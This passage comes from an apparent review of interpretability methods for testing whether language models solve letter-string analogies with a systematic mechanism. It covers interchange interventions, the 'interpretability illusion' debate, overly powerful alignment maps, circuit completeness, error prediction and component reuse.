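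| The whole main activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction is suspicious because swapping it had a much larger effect than swapping the whole layer containing it. The researchers found directions like this even after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the main activation, which every update to a token position must pass through, and checking any result by other means.

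Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They say that h₃, the unit the small network uses to compute its output, would also fail the check in the second row of the table. Removing the part of h₃'s direction that has no effect on the output reduces the result of the swap from 5 to 1.8. They also regard 4.2% as a plain failure to find the signal, since GPT-2 solves over 90% of the problems. They argue that changes in preference can exaggerate an effect. A swap that lowers the probability of an answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the model's preference without changing its answer.

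Wu and colleagues' strongest criticism concerns another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way can succeed by always producing the donor's answer, which is uninteresting. Wu and colleagues say researchers should fit an alignment on many examples and test it on others.

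In practice, the two groups agree on which direction in GPT-2 is the good one. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction in the main activation had an IIA of 70%, and the one in the MLP had 4%. Makelov and colleagues reasonably reply that small effects can matter, since three parts that each remove half the preference could together change the answer. For letter strings, the dispute suggests reporting both measures, using the main activation, and comparing each direction with the whole activation around it. Wessel and Yang and colleagues replaced the entire outputs of attention heads, which avoids the problem with directions, but they scored individual heads by changes in logits rather than by changed answers.

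### Maps that are too powerful

A rotation is a simple way to match activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof has a few other assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output.

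Letter strings make the proof easier to understand. If an activation still contains all the letters of the source, a sufficiently complex matching function can compute the relation from them, even if the language model never does. After the swap, the function can produce an activation that makes the language model write h j k l. The causal model then appears to fit because the matching function has solved the analogy.

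Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They used the same kind of sentence about Mary and John, and a causal model with one variable for the order of the names. With a complex non-linear function, they reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm to two small trained models that never learned the task. A linear function came close to 100% only on a fully trained model that could do the task.

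The comparison with random weights is therefore a useful safeguard. If an alignment had an IIA of 85% on a trained model and 80% on a copy with random weights, most of the first score would come from the matching function. Restricting the function to rotations also helps, but a model may represent some variables in a way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no agreed principle for how complex the function should be. Researchers who use probes had the same debate and never resolved it.

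To make the result less dependent on that choice, researchers should fit the alignment on one format, such as letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, then leave it unchanged and measure IIA on others, such as an altered alphabet or temperatures. A function that had learned to solve the first format would not be expected to give the right answers on the others. Held-out examples in the same format are not enough, because Sutter and colleagues' functions also succeeded on new sentences of the same kind.

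### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even with strict rules for matching, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in several ways. It can check that at least one input is true but not both, or check whether each input is true alone and combine the results.

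Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits that perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. They also tested two algorithms and found that each had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in more than one location in the network. These standards therefore could not identify a single mechanism, even in a network with six hidden neurons.

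The result may overstate the problem for larger tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a swap of one variable has only 16 combinations of base and donor, and two algorithms can easily agree on all of them. Letter strings allow many more cases where the algorithms could disagree, but researchers have to test those cases. In a study with just two relations, "advance the last letter" and "move the first letter back", a model with one switch and a model with separate variables for position and direction would make the same prediction for every complete swap. Adding the partial swaps, or the relations "advance the first letter" and "move the last letter back", would distinguish the two models.

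Researchers should therefore write out both hypotheses as causal models and report an IIA for each. An IIA of 90% for a systematic model would be much weaker evidence if a collection of five rules scored 88% on the same swaps. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a looser standard, under which an explanation only has to predict or control the network's behaviour. Two explanations could both meet that standard, but the dispute about analogy is over which process occurs, so settling it requires tests on which the two hypotheses predict different results.

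### Whether the parts are enough

To test whether a set of parts is the whole mechanism, researchers have to disable everything else. They could replace each of the other parts' outputs with its average over many problems that use different relations, so that the average favours no particular answer. The remaining circuit should then give the same answers as the full model, including the wrong ones. Méloux and colleagues measure this with the circuit error, the proportion of inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree.

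Causal scrubbing is a stricter version. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as resampling that should preserve behaviour. The researcher replaces activations with those from other problems that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, if an activation holds only "advance the last letter", one taken from m n o p → m n o q should work as well as one from a b c d → a b c e. If accuracy falls, the activation must also hold something that the hypothesis leaves out.

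Nobody seems to have run either test on analogies. Yang and colleagues disabled only the heads they had found. Wessel's results suggest that the three types of head are not the whole circuit, because patching all of them from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt did not raise accuracy to the ten-example level. Wessel thinks this is probably because the search misses earlier parts that serve both rules.

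Searching one head at a time can also miss information that several heads carry together. When Wu and colleagues looked for the name-order signal in GPT-2, the best direction in any single head of the relevant layer had an IIA of 0%, while a direction in the heads' combined output had an IIA of about 48%.

Repeating a completeness test with more and more relations could help distinguish the two explanations. A systematic mechanism should need few additional parts for each new relation beyond those that represent the relation itself, whereas a collection of heuristics should need a new set of parts for each one, although heuristics can share parts, as they do in arithmetic.

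### Predicting errors problem by problem

A correct account of a mechanism should predict which problems a model will get wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using tasks that included symbol manipulation, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the variables of a causal model are present in the activations for a given problem. The other uses the values of those variables to predict whether the answer will be correct. Both methods predicted correctness well on familiar kinds of problem, and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods that used activations without regard to their causal role.

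They measured predictive success by the area under the ROC curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy would be a poor measure because, if a model solves 90% of the problems, always predicting success would be right 90% of the time without any knowledge of the mechanism.

For analogies, each account can predict the answer itself, not just whether it will be correct. If the source calls for moving the first letter back, but the activations for position and direction encode "last" and "successor", the systematic account predicts the wrong answer i j k m. If they encode "first" and "successor", it predicts j j k l. The heuristic account makes different predictions, such as b d e f in the altered alphabet whenever the neurons for the ordinary alphabet are strongly active. Researchers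 could write down both sets of predictions before looking at the answers.

Researchers would also need to compare these predictions with simpler ones based on string length, relation type or the model's confidence, because a variable that is weaker on hard problems could predict errors just by reflecting difficulty.

The existing evidence on analogies is partial. *The Curious Case of Analogies* found the relation in activations more often when the model solved the analogy, but this difference between solved and unsolved problems as groups is not a prediction for each problem. The concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues often matched the relation in the examples even when the model gave the wrong word, so predictions based on them would have been wrong in those cases.

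### Reuse across relations and formats

If a model has one mechanism for analogy, the parts that solve one kind of problem should also help solve others. There is good evidence that language models can reuse parts in this way. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium completes the sentences about Mary and John with how it answers questions about the colours of listed objects. The two tasks shared about 78% of the attention heads in their circuits, and these heads worked in largely the same way.

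*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that a model either will or won't reuse the same heads in a new setting. Its design is better than counting shared heads. The researchers chose a set of heads using symbolic prompts, then compared the same set's effect on ordinary-language prompts with that of an equally large set chosen for those prompts. The set chosen with symbolic prompts had some effect, which supports partial reuse. But both tasks required a yes or no, so the shared heads might have been handling the answer and not the reasoning before it.

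The evidence on analogies has the same problem. In Gemma, the leading symbolic induction and retrieval heads were the same for random tokens and letter strings. But in both tasks, the model completes an unfinished example by following the ones before it, and the retrieval head might serve any task with that layout. A better test would choose heads using letter strings, then try to use those heads to change the model's answers to word problems with a different layout and form of answer.

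Suppose patching heads chosen on word problems produces the predicted answer 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the same number of heads chosen on letter strings and 10% for random heads. The letter-string heads then have (60 − 10) / (75 − 10), or about 77%, of the effect of the word-problem heads. A value near 100% across many relations and formats would be hard to explain with separate routines for each, while a value near zero would be hard to reconcile with a single mechanism.

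Researchers have run only one of these three tests, reuse, in any form on analogies. Yang and colleagues and Wessel compared which attention heads mattered for different tasks, and Opiełka and colleagues moved vectors between languages and question formats. Nobody seems to have chosen a complete set of parts using one kind of analogy and then measured how well that same set performs on other kinds.

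### When the model reasons in writing

All the interventions on analogies so far have used models that answer immediately. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering is harder to test, because the relation can be in the activations, in the text, or in both. If an experimenter swaps the relation at one token, the model may recompute the original from the source at a later token. An unchanged answer would therefore not show that the swap had missed the relation.

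The causal model therefore needs another variable, the rule the model writes down. Researchers could test each link separately. They could swap the relation in the activations just before the model states its rule and see whether it writes "move the first letter back" instead of "advance the last letter". They could also change the written rule, leave the source unchanged, and see whether the answer becomes h j k l. If the written rule and a swapped activation represented different relations, the answer would show which had more influence. Since a model's reasoning can vary between runs, each test would require many runs with and without the change.

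Written reasoning also changes what a positive result would mean. A model might state a general rule, find each letter in the printed alphabet, and apply the rule one step at a time, yet use a narrow heuristic for each step. Changing the written rule would then change the answer as a systematic account predicts, while swaps within a single step might reveal only a heuristic that copies the next item in a list. Researchers would have to say whether their claim was about the whole written procedure or the computation that produces each token.
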